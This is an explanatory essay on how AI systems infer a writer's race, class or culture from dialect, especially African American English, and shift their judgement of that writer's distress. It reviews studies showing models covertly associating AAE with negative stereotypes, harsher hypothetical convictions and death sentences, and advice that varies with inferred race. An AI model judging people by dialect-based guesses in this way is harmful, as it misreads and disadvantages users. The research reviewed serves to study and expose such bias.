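# How errors compound when AI infers a person's group from dialect and then adjusts its reading of their distress

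## From a message to an adjusted judgement of distress

Emotion recognition software assigns emotions, or a degree of distress, to what people write. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, list therapy chatbots, well-being monitoring and hiring among the software's uses. General-purpose chatbots make similar judgements, less formally, whenever a user describes a bad week. Writing also carries traces of the writer's background, which a system can use to guess their race, class or culture. The system can then adjust its judgement of distress to what is supposedly typical of that group.

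Take an invented message, sent late one night to a support service:

> I be up all night, my chest tight, and I don't tell nobody nothing no more.

The writer is using African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans and some other people use. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that schools and media treat as neutral, and it dominates language models' training data. In SAE, the message would be roughly "I'm usually awake all night, my chest is tight, and I don't tell anybody anything anymore."

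A system that adjusts for group handles the message in four steps. The numbers here are fictional.

1. **It reads the distress.** On a scale from 0 to 10, it gives the message a 5.
2. **It guesses a group.** From the grammar, it classes the writer as African American, and perhaps as poor.
3. **It applies that group's norm.** A group norm is the average way in which members of a group supposedly express or report distress. Suppose the norm is that members understate their distress by two points. The system adds two and arrives at 7.
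4. **It acts on the result.** The service calls in a counsellor at 6 or above and sends a standard reply below that, so this writer gets a counsellor. Elsewhere the action might be a referral, a place in a queue or the wording of a chatbot's answer.

If *r* is the reading and *c(g)* is the group-norm correction for the guessed group *g*, the adjusted judgement is *r + c(g)*, and the action depends on whether that sum reaches a threshold. The correction can also be negative. If the norm were that the group expresses distress strongly, a message with a reading of 7 might drop to 5, and no counsellor would come. Because *c* depends only on *g*, everyone assigned to the same group gets the same correction.

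Each step can fail. The reading has a false positive rate (how often the classifier reports an emotion that is absent) and a false negative rate (how often it misses one that is present). The guess can produce misassignment, which means placing a person in a group they don't belong to. The norm can be right on average but wrong for this writer, because members of a group differ in how they express distress (within-group variation). In the example, the adjusted score is 7, but the correct score is 5 for a member who understates nothing and 9 for one who understates by four points.

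These failures may not be independent. The grammar the system uses to make its guess in step 2 is also part of the text it scores in step 1, so one unfamiliar construction can cause errors in both steps.

### The grammar in the message

"I be up all night" contains habitual "be". APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE, part of an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, explains that this "be" marks an event or state as recurring. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, so the writer of the message is describing repeated sleepless nights. Anyone who reads "be" as a mistake for "am" will think the message is about tonight.

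"My chest tight" has no "is". Linguists call this an absent copula, and the meaning is the same as in the SAE sentence. APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker* gives an example with both features: "She be telling people she eight", meaning that she is always telling people she is eight. Speakers can't leave the verb out everywhere. They almost always keep the "'m" in "I'm", so "I tired" would be a poor imitation of the dialect.

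The end of the message uses negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation. A reader who assumes the negatives cancel each other out will misread the content. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots that produce AAE, describes the extra negatives as intensifying the negation.

Another feature matters for distress, though it does not appear in the invented message. Stressed "been", which linguists write as BIN, places the start of something in the distant past, so "I BIN tired" means the speaker has been tired for a long time and still is. Ordinary typing does not show the stress, so "I been tired" looks like "I've been tired" with the "'ve" missing, and the reader loses the information about duration. Habitual "be" and stressed BIN show how often something happens or how long it has lasted, which is much of what anyone judging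 distress needs to know.

People also use these features to different degrees, and the same person may use several in one message and none in the next. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure dialect density, or how many features of a dialect a text contains, rather than assign a yes-or-no label. Dorn and colleagues score each feature between 0 and 1 and take the average. They treat this average as an approximation of how much AAE a text contains, and warn against equating it with anyone's identity.

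### Dialect, race, class and culture

Finch and colleagues repeat an often-cited estimate from Rickford's 1999 work that about 80% of African Americans speak AAE, and add that some speakers are not African American. The estimate is easy to misuse because a system looking at a message needs the chance that someone who writes this way is African American, while the 80% figure is the chance that an African American person speaks AAE.

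Inferring from habitual "be" that a writer is poor is a separate step from inferring that they are African American, and it can be wrong in its own ways. APiCS Online associates AAE with working-class African Americans, but also notes that some speakers use it only in certain close networks, so someone might write AAE to a cousin and SAE to a clinic. Other groups have also adopted some AAE features, and Dorn and colleagues mention queer communities as one example.

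A correction should be based on the writer's culture, since norms about showing or hiding distress are cultural. But culture does not correspond neatly to grammar either. Dorn and colleagues give the example "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which often signals banter among African Americans. Nothing in its grammar is distinctive of AAE, so a system that relies on dialect features would not adjust its reading, even when the writer's culture affects the meaning. A person can also write dense AAE but have quite different habits from their neighbours about disclosing pain.

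The system makes three inferences between reading the invented message and adding the two extra points. It infers a race or class from the grammar, attributes a culture to that race or class, and then assumes that this one writer has the culture's average habit.

### Why adjust at all

The motive for adjusting is respectable. People with low expectations may report less suffering than they experience, so a system that takes everyone's words at face value could overlook those who are worst off.

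The economist Amartya Sen (1985) made a philosophical argument for this worry in *The Standard of Living*. He objected to measuring how well people live by how satisfied they are or how far they get what they want, because hardship shapes desire. People with no hope of getting something tend to stop wanting it, and Sen wrote of the destitute and the battered having "the courage to desire little". Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Sen accepted that the desires of rich and poor could be compared, but thought the comparison gives a distorted picture of their lives.

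Sen later raised a related doubt about self-reported illness in a 2002 editorial, which *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) quotes at length. The state of Kerala had India's highest literacy and longevity, but also its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where lives were shorter and schools and clinics much worse, had one of the lowest rates. Sen argued that people with education and medical care are better able to recognise their own illnesses, so Bihar's low rate of perceived illness does not mean that illness is rare there. The United States fitted the pattern, with higher reported rates than Kerala for the same diseases.

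The gap remained in the 2025 round of India's national health survey. According to Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*, 39.7% of people in Kerala reported an ailment in the previous 15 days, against 9.9% in Bihar and 13.1% nationally. Kerala's older population explains some of this but surely not all. South First's *Kerala's healthcare paradox* (2026) gives 17% for Keralites aged 15 to 29, against 4.5% for that age group nationally. Reporting also changes over time. The National Statistics Office's *Household Social Consumption* (2026) puts the national rate at 7.5% in 2017–18 and links the rise since then to earlier detection. If that is even partly right, a norm based on the older survey would already be out of date.

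The evidence is mixed on whether disadvantaged *individuals* report less illness. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) found that people with no education reported more illness in Indian survey data than the most educated did. Srinivasan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with data from 2014. Yet they also summarise an earlier analysis of Kerala in which the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* also cites surveys in which wealthier Indians report more illness, even though mortality is worse among the poor.

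The finding on education is evidence against the claim that disadvantaged people report less illness than others. But they may still report less illness than they have. If poor people are much sicker than rich people, they can do this and still report more illness than rich people do.

Testing the weaker claim requires a measure of illness that does not depend on the person's own account. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compares survey answers from Indians aged 45 and over with blood pressure and lung function tests on the same people. The answers greatly understated both hypertension and lung disease. But the survey asked whether a health professional had ever told respondents that they had the condition, so much of the gap could reflect missed diagnoses rather than reticence. High blood pressure also often causes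 no symptoms to report.

Distress is a harder case because no instrument measures it the way a cuff measures blood pressure. In a 1992 lecture that Srinivasan and colleagues also quote, Sen observed that a headache or nausea is itself part of being ill, so it is hard to avoid giving priority to the sufferer's own perception. Distress seems more like a headache than like hypertension in this respect.

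Low expectations might leave a person feeling less distress, less able to recognise it, or less willing to mention it. Sen's argument about desire mostly concerns feeling, and the Kerala comparison concerns recognition. A correction for underreporting, which means expressing less distress than one has, best fits a person who is unwilling to mention their distress and may fit one who fails to recognise it. It does not fit a person who feels less distress because they have accepted bad circumstances. That person may well be owed better circumstances, but adding two points to their distress score would overstate their distress. Sen's work is a good reason to doubt that silence means contentment, but a designer cannot use it to decide how many points to add, or for whom.

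The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns gives a related warning in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Outsiders can mistake a practical constraint for a state of mind, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class, and so find adaptation where there is none. Robeyns doubts that a rigid formula can make this judgement and recommends close attention to context. The expression *r + c(g)* is a very rigid formula. The invented message includes some context, because the writer mentions no longer telling anybody anything, which is direct evidence of withholding and requires no guess about race.

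### Formal and informal corrections

A formal correction is an adjustment that designers write into a scoring rule, like the two points in the example. Somebody chose the number, perhaps from a survey or a clinical sample. An auditor can find it, ask for the evidence behind it and remove it.

In an informal correction, which has no such number, a language model takes the same distress more or less seriously because of what the writing suggests about the writer, even without an instruction to consider the user's background. It might recommend a therapist to one user and a free helpline to another who has described the same distress. This is a form of implicit personalization, in which a model infers an unstated trait of the user and changes its answer accordingly. *IP-Dialog* (2025) credits Jin and colleagues (2024) with introducing the concept. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025),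 a study of how ChatGPT responds to inferred political orientation, criticises the practice for reducing people to "feature vectors", bundles of traits that leave out most of who they are.

That definition covers only attributes the model has inferred. If the writer had mentioned being Black, a model that took this into account would be using a stated attribute. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect their users over time, distinguishes the two cases and calls adjustment to a model's own inferences "second-order personalising". The researchers told their model to use what participants had disclosed and not to speculate further, so their findings cover only stated attributes.

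Informal corrections are harder to find than formal ones because a language model may never produce a separate distress score or name a group. The four steps describe what its answer could depend on, but the model may not compute them in that order. An informal correction also doesn't need a rationale like Sen's. A designer worried about underreporting would raise the reading, but a model that has learned a stereotype from its training data might lower it.

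Since there is no rule to inspect, researchers have to compare outputs. In matched guise probing, they give a model the same content in two dialects, here AAE and SAE, and compare its judgements of the writers. A difference may reflect dialect prejudice, in which dialect features alone cause less favourable judgements of a writer, with no mention of any group. It therefore does not prove that the model inferred anyone's race. Deleting race from a system's inputs and scoring rules would not remove dialect prejudice, because the message would still contain the dialect's grammar.

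## How a model guesses a writer's group, and how often it is wrong

The system read "I be up all night" in the invented message and guessed that the writer was African American. Designers can add a classifier to make such guesses, which is a separate program that scores the dialect of a text or names the writer's group. Even without a classifier, a general-purpose language model may pick up information about the user's group as it processes a conversation, and its answer may then depend on that information. Anyone with labelled examples can test a classifier, but with a language model, researchers first have to find out whether it has made a guess.

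### Classifiers that score dialect

Some classifiers look for grammatical features one at a time, such as habitual "be" or an absent copula. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) measured how well language models identify such features when prompted. A linguist marked five features by hand in 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. The study compared those marks with the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning), and an older classifier trained on the same collection of interviews.

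Recall is the share of real instances that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. F1 combines the two into one score with a maximum of 1. Gemini with reasoning reached 0.84, and 0.91 with a prompt it had written to reduce false alarms. Everything else scored between 0.62 and 0.73. The language models found most real instances but also reported many false ones. With the standard prompts, which were the same for every model, about half the detections by GPT-4.1 mini and by Gemini without reasoning were wrong. For the missing "-s" in "when he come down here", more than three quarters were wrong. In nearly all of these errors, the model had quoted real speech but misclassified it. The linguist who marked the answer key worked alone and was not an AAE speaker, so the key probably contains some mistakes too.

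The excerpts also suggest that there is usually little evidence of dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues chose interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well, which should bring out the dialect. Still, 37 of the 100 excerpts contained none of the five features, so even a perfect detector of those features would have found nothing in them. Only 22 contained more than one, while the invented message has three in a single sentence. AAE has many more than five features, so a longer list would catch more.

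Other classifiers compare a text with writing from known places. To build the best-known one, in 2016, the computer scientist Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues linked the coordinates of tweets to census figures on who lived there. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses this detector and describes how it works. The detector was trained on 60 million tweets and gives four probabilities for any new text: that it is African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic or other.

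The census describes a neighbourhood, not the person tweeting from it. Tweets by a white teenager in a mostly Black neighbourhood would have contributed to the detector's model of AAE, and tweets by a Black professional in a mostly white suburb would have contributed to its model of white-aligned English. The data are also old. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) still uses the associated collection of 1.1 million tweets as a sample of human AAE, but most of those tweets date from 2013, and online vocabulary has changed a great deal since then.

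Both types of classifier estimate something about a text. The step from dialect to race comes on top, with its own error rate.

### Guesses that nobody asked for

A language model can pick up information about a user's group without an add-on. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. If the activations differ reliably depending on the user's apparent group, they contain information about the group that could affect the model's answer, even if the model never mentions the group.

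In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) looked for information about a user's group in three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating a trait such as their race, and then asked for advice six times. Each request mentioned one item, which was either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. The researchers collected the stereotypes from social science articles and an existing bias test. The cues were foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, not dialect.

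To see what the model had picked up, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the model's activations. They also asked the model directly ("What is my race?") and made requests whose answer would depend on the user's group, such as a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture.

When asked directly about the user, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But after conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Gemma predicted an Asian user 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. On Llama, the probe's rate rose from zero to 24.6%. When the simulated user asked Llama for the festival story after one of these conversations, the story featured Korean street food and K-pop. A company that checked for hidden guesses by asking its chatbot about the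 user would probably miss them.

Stating an identity makes a wrong guess less likely but doesn't rule it out. In some conversations, the user stated an identity at the start and then mentioned items associated with another group. For several combinations, including some where users had said they were white, the probe on Gemma predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one (56% to 74% of the time, against 24% to 39%). The probe on Llama matched the stated race much more often, but still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Pushing the model's activations towards the stated identity could correct this. When the user had stated no identity, pushing the activations towards "no information" made the stereotyped group appear in even more of the stories and recommendations.

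A probe shows that the model's activations contain information about the writer's group, but not that the model uses it. The researchers also read the activations after inserting the words "I think the race of this user is", which more or less prompts the model to guess.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use the group they infer. They had GPT-4o write matched dialogues for 50 scenarios. Within each scenario, the topics stayed the same, but the user's turns contained either five cues for one group or neutral filler. Every dialogue ended with the same request for five film recommendations. Black cues significantly changed the recommendations of all five models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, while White cues did so for none.

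For each scenario, the researchers then took the activations at the end of the film request and subtracted the neutral version from the cued one:

ΔA = A(cued) − A(neutral)

They call this difference the activation contrast. They measured it in the layers that carried the cue's effect and divided its size by the size of the activations for the film request alone. This gives one number per scenario, and the recommendations tended to change more when that number was larger. For Black cues, the correlation between this number and the increase in films associated with Black identity was between 0.72 and 0.85, depending on the model. The study's highest correlation was 0.87, between the number for Asian cues in Llama and a measure of how far the film descriptions had moved.

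A correlation could still be a by-product, so they also intervened. They averaged the contrasts for one type of cue into a single direction, *v*, and removed it from the activations, *h*, while the model was writing its answer:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α = 1 removes the direction exactly, and larger values reverse it. At α = 5, in dialogues that combined race cues with age or gender cues, the share of race-associated films in Qwen3-8B's responses fell by 9 to 13 percentage points. Removing a random direction did almost nothing. Telling the model to ignore demographics usually had a smaller effect than removing the direction, and on Mistral it sometimes backfired.

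This is decent evidence that the activation contrast helps cause the change in recommendations, but it is a poor basis for a fix. Recommendations of films associated with the targeted trait fell significantly in only seven of 18 settings, and removing race from Qwen3-8B also removed much of its response to age.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Most of the cues were foods, hobbies and cultural references such as a Kwanzaa celebration. A model might recommend films about Black families to someone who mentions Kwanzaa because the subjects are related, without guessing anything about the person. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this kind of association from a guess about identity, and they don't claim that the models infer an identity first. Users who ask for film recommendations also often want the model to follow up on a cultural reference.

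### How often models get race right

Results for cultural references may not apply to dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared how different ways of signalling that a user was Black changed the advice that models gave. Names and outright statements of race changed the advice in similar ways (a correlation of about 0.84). The effects of dialect were less similar, with an average correlation of 0.49 with those of the other signals.

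The same researchers ran the most direct test of whether models guess race from AAE. They had a model rewrite requests for medical, salary and legal advice in AAE, and a native speaker reviewed the results. One request began "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." They asked three models whether the user was Black, White or unknown. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 9.7% of the AAE requests and Llama 3.1 for 14.5%. OLMo 2 almost never did. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 each answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

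These low figures are not error rates, because "unknown" is a sensible answer to a short request from a stranger, whatever its grammar. But Llama and OLMo gave that answer unevenly, labelling nearly all the requests with no cue as White. Only GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" to those. A White default might explain why White cues had no effect on film recommendations, since a model that already treats users without cues as White would recommend the same films either way. Or the White cues may have been blander.

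When models guessed a user's race, their salary advice varied with the guess. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries about $1,239 higher to users it took to be Black than to users it took to be White, and Llama recommended about $427 more. Once the researchers accounted for the guess, the race they had meant to signal had no significant effect of its own. OLMo never labelled an AAE request as coming from a Black user, yet its advice changed with dialect more than any other model's, by between 4% and 8%. Testing only whether OLMo guessed race would not have revealed this effect.

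Those requests had no real authors, so nobody could check the guesses. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their own race in a survey. The average post was only slightly longer than the invented message. From single posts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the author's race correctly 79% of the time, about what it would have scored by always guessing white, since 79% of the authors were white. It correctly identified 96% of white authors, 22% of Hispanic authors and 17% of Black authors. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly refused to guess.

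More text did not help much in a test by Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, 2026). They gave Kimi K2.6 whole conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries, and compared the model's guesses with what those people had said about themselves. The table shows the results of both studies. The scores are roughly the percentage of correct guesses, and the last column is the score a program would get by always naming the most common group.

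| Trait | Model and text | Score | Always naming the commonest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Claude Sonnet 4.5, single posts | 79 | 79 |
| Ethnicity | Kimi K2.6, conversations | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | Kimi K2.6, conversations | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Religion | Kimi K2.6, conversations | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| English proficiency | Kimi K2.6, conversations | 70.4 | 58.9 |

Probes on two smaller models beat this baseline in some layers, so the activations hold a little more information than the models' answers do. The probes were still weak, and the best scored around 70 out of 100 even with only two equally common groups to choose between.

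This is far below the 98.8% in the miso soup study. Planted stereotypes are easy to detect because researchers chose them to be, and real people mostly don't talk like that. Models may well do better with more writing from one person, and the 2026 study cites earlier work in which they came close to human performance on social media posts. Newer models are also available now and may guess better.

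In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested language models on voter files from Florida and North Carolina in which people had reported their race. The models classified up to 84.7% of voters correctly, mainly from names, compared with 68.2% for an older method that uses surname and location. A support service that stores its users' names could therefore guess their race much more accurately from their names than from their messages.

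### Class and culture

Models appear to guess class less accurately than race. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, Claude's guesses about income and education were no better than always naming the most common bracket. Kimi's score for education matched random guessing among three levels.

Part of the reason may be that individual words reveal little about a writer's class. In *The AI Gap* (2025), Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy looked for words that distinguished the prompts of lower-, middle- and upper-class users. Upper-class users tended to use "kindly" and "draft" more, and middle-class users "fun" and "holiday", but they found no significant differences overall. The topics people asked about did vary with class in their data.

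The topic of a conversation can have the same effect as a guess about the writer's group, even when the model makes no guess. In the 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, topic predicted a model's later advice better than any fact about the user. Conversations about job hunting led to lower salary recommendations, and younger users were more likely to have had these conversations. A model could therefore recommend lower salaries to young people without estimating their age. Similarly, a model might respond to a message about overdue rent as it would to a poor person, even if the writer is a landlord.

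Models consistently associate certain ways of writing with class, even though their guesses about a writer's education are poor when researchers can check them. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that all 19 models tested rated the same sentence as less likely to come from an educated speaker when it was in AAE. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) found that models often produce approximations or caricatures when they write in the style of communities with different incomes.

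There is no comparable score for culture, because the studies measured labels that only partly overlap with it. Kimi failed to beat the baseline on religion. It did beat the baseline on English proficiency, which is some evidence of a person's language background. Using names and other records, Dasanaike's models identified the religious sect of Lebanese voters 64.3% of the time and caste in Indian land records 74% of the time. Even if the writer's religion were certain, a model would still have to guess how people around the writer talk about pain.

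### What a fairly good detector gets wrong

Suppose that a support service has a much better detector than any of these. The figures here are illustrative. The group makes up 13% of users, and the detector catches 80% of members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| Others | 87 | 783 | 870 |
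| Total | 191 | 809 | 1,000 |

Only 104 of the 191 flagged users are members, or about 54%. The other 87 are misassignments, and the detector misses 26 members, a fifth of the group. In general, if *p* is the group's share of users, *s* the share of members the detector catches and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged user is a member is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

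The result depends heavily on *p*. The same detector would be right for about 89% of the users it flagged if half of all users were members, and for about 20% if 3% were. Dasanaike's 84.7% comes from samples balanced by race, so it doesn't show how often a label would be right in an ordinary population.

This detector's overall accuracy is misleading. It classifies 88.7% of users correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be correct for 87%.

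A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more members of the group. If it halved the share of non-members flagged to 5% but caught only 60% of members, about 64% of flagged users would be members. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of guessing demographics from names, found that every prompt change that made models answer for more people also made those answers less accurate.

Errors also accumulate when a system guesses repeatedly. If it kept every flag, and its errors were independent from one message to the next, 65% of non-members would be wrongly flagged at least once within ten messages. The real figure would be lower, because errors would repeat for the same people. A system could realistically store its guesses in this way. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, ChatGPT saved a user's opinions on topics such as abortion and gun control to its memory, and its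 answers to other questions in new sessions then followed the political leaning those opinions suggested.

Claude recognised 17% of Black authors, far fewer than the 80% assumed in the example. It misclassified only 4% of white authors, but there were nine times as many white authors as Black authors. If it labelled just half of the misclassified white authors as Black, that label was wrong more often than right.

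The errors wouldn't be random either. A detector that relies on dialect will miss group members who write in SAE and wrongly flag outsiders who have picked up AAE from friends or online. Any adjustment the service bases on these guesses will therefore include some outsiders and leave out some members.

### One writer, several styles

Most people have several ways of writing and move between them depending on the audience and the subject, which linguists call style shifting. A dialect detector would classify the same person differently in a message to a cousin than in a message to a clinic.

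Audience is the best-known influence. De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews by African American interviewers close to the speaker because people may move towards standard forms with an outsider. They based this precaution on earlier sociolinguistic work, not their own findings. A support service is very much an outsider, so some AAE speakers will write to it in SAE. Chatbots may strengthen this shift. When the researchers had models continue the interviews, between 5% and 7.5% of the models' turns contained any of the five AAE features, compared with 14% of the real turns. If users adapt to the chatbot's language, as people often do in conversation, they will tend to drift towards SAE.

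Emotion may have the opposite effect. In interviews in New York in the 1960s, the linguist William Labov asked people whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed. He expected people absorbed in such a story to pay less attention to how they spoke and slip into their everyday speech. In his recordings, they often seemed to, though later researchers have argued that audience affects how people speak more than attention does.

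This may not apply to a typed message. A distressed person might type quickly and not bother with standard grammar, or might write more carefully than usual so that an institution takes them seriously. None of the tests of group guessing described above varied the writer's emotional state, so they don't show which is more common.

If Labov's pattern holds in writing, the system would be most likely to assign AAE speakers to a group when they are most distressed. If the writer of the invented message described the same sleeplessness in SAE the next afternoon, the two-point correction would disappear. A dialect density score would change gradually instead of flipping like a yes-or-no label, but it would still change while the writer's background, and perhaps their distress, stayed the same.

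## What dialect alone leads a model to assume about a writer

Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model almost never labels the writer as Black, as OLMo 2's advice showed. Researchers usually test for this kind of prejudice with matched guise probing.

### How matched guise probing works

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts an experiment that linguists have run on people since 1960. In the original experiment, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects, often by the same speaker, and rate each voice for traits such as intelligence. The 2024 study used language models instead of listeners and tweets instead of recordings.

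Applied to the invented message, the test would run like this:

1. Put the AAE version into a prompt that stops just before a description, such as: A person who says "I be up all night" tends to be
2. Read off the probability that the model gives to a particular next word, say "lazy". The model doesn't have to write anything.
3. Do the same with the SAE version.
4. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.

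Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the SAE version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. Equal probabilities would give 0, and the reverse result would give −0.69. Over *n* pairs of texts, the score for a word *x* is the average:

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ P(x | AAE text *i*) / P(x | SAE text *i*) ]

A positive score means the model associates the word more with AAE. The model's general tendency to use a word doesn't raise the score, because it affects both probabilities and cancels out. Small changes to the prompt can shift the probabilities unpredictably, so the researchers averaged over nine prompts.

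The score can detect differences that would never appear in a model's answers. It also ignores how likely the word was to begin with, so a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% counts as much as one from 20% to 40%, even though only the larger rise would often change what a user sees.

Most of the evidence comes from 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation replaces "I be" with "I am". Some pairs match less well, including two printed in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the same study. One mistranslates "finna", which means "about to", as "finally". In the other, the AAE tweet contains the n-word and the SAE version has "a guy", so a model might rate the AAE tweet as ruder because of that word rather than the grammar.

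Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on unrelated AAE and SAE tweets. That comparison is less controlled but more realistic, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

### What the first tests found

The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five are now old, so the results are best treated as historical evidence.

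The adjectives came from a series of surveys, beginning in 1933, in which psychologists asked Americans to pick the traits that best described various ethnic groups. The models' associations with AAE were closest to the stereotypes of African Americans in the 1933 survey, and their top adjectives were less favourable than those in any of the surveys. GPT-4 associated AAE most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

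The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. Jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest association with AAE, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. In general, the models associated AAE more strongly with less prestigious jobs. This relationship was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, which mostly linked AAE with music and entertainment.

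The best-known results come from hypothetical trials. The prompt described someone accused of an unspecified crime, gave a tweet as that person's statement, and had the model choose between "acquitted" and "convicted". Models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. In a second version, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a sentence of life or death. Models chose death 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE.

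Those figures pool matched and unmatched tweets. In the matched pairs alone, the gap in convictions was wider (67.6% for AAE against 59.1% for SAE) and the gap in death sentences was narrower (27.3% against 24.3%). GPT-4 convicted 49.8% of AAE speakers and 35.3% of SAE speakers.

The overall rates mean little because the models had no evidence and only two words to choose from. The differences show that dialect can change a decision when the models have no other information. Dialect would probably matter less in a case with real evidence, which the study left out to isolate dialect's effect.

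### Typos and other dialects

The models may have been reacting to any text that looks wrong or unfamiliar. To check, Hofmann and colleagues measured stereotype strength, which is the average score of the adjectives that the 1933 survey linked to African Americans minus the average score of the other adjectives. A value of zero means that a text evokes those stereotypes no more than its SAE counterpart does.

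| Text compared with AAE | Its stereotype strength | Strength for AAE in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Stories in Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) | 0.029 |
| SAE tweets with random errors | 0.048 | 0.097 |
| Southern "fixin to" | 0.033 | 0.070 (for "finna") |

The values are comparable only within a row because each test used different texts. For the random errors, a program altered about a quarter of the words in tweets by adding, deleting or swapping letters or whole words. The altered tweets had half the effect of real AAE. Some of this effect may come from errors that happen to resemble AAE, such as a missing "is". An error that AAE speakers don't make, "he am going", had no effect. The models also predicted the altered tweets less well than the AAE tweets, so the stereotypes don't simply follow from difficulty in processing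 the text.

Of the eight features tested, habitual "be" had the strongest effect, at 0.111, compared with 0.058 for the absent copula and only 0.013 for the missing "-s" in "she sing". The effect was also stronger in sentences with at least three AAE features, which averaged 0.069, than in sentences with one, which averaged 0.029. The invented message opens with habitual "be" and has three features in a single sentence, so it resembles the text that evoked the strongest stereotypes.

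These controls have two weaknesses. Apart from the density test, the researchers ran them only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the three oldest models. The controls also measured only stereotypes about African Americans. The low score for Appalachian English shows that it evokes those stereotypes less, but models might still associate it with equally harsh stereotypes about Appalachians that the list of adjectives didn't capture.

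### Larger models and human feedback

Larger models predicted African American English text better, but they did not stereotype its writers less. In T5, stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest version to 0.113 in the largest, while in GPT-2 it barely changed with size. GPT-3.5 had the highest value, 0.187, but its training also differed from that of the other models, so size may not be the reason.

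The other hope was human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. The researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. They rated the top adjectives on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). With feedback, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named Black people, but it did not change significantly when the prompt contained only AAE (−1.15 to −1.03).

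Hofmann and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches models to avoid openly racist statements, but the training examples don't teach them to treat AAE and SAE alike. This is plausible, but one pair of models is limited evidence. Developers have also changed their training methods a great deal since GPT-3.5.

### One text at a time, or two side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test more recent models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, arranged in opposed pairs such as calmness and aggression, or articulation and incoherence. The study also compared the probabilities behind those ratings. The prompts asked about the tweet's content rather than its writer's character, which is closer to what a distress scorer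 does.

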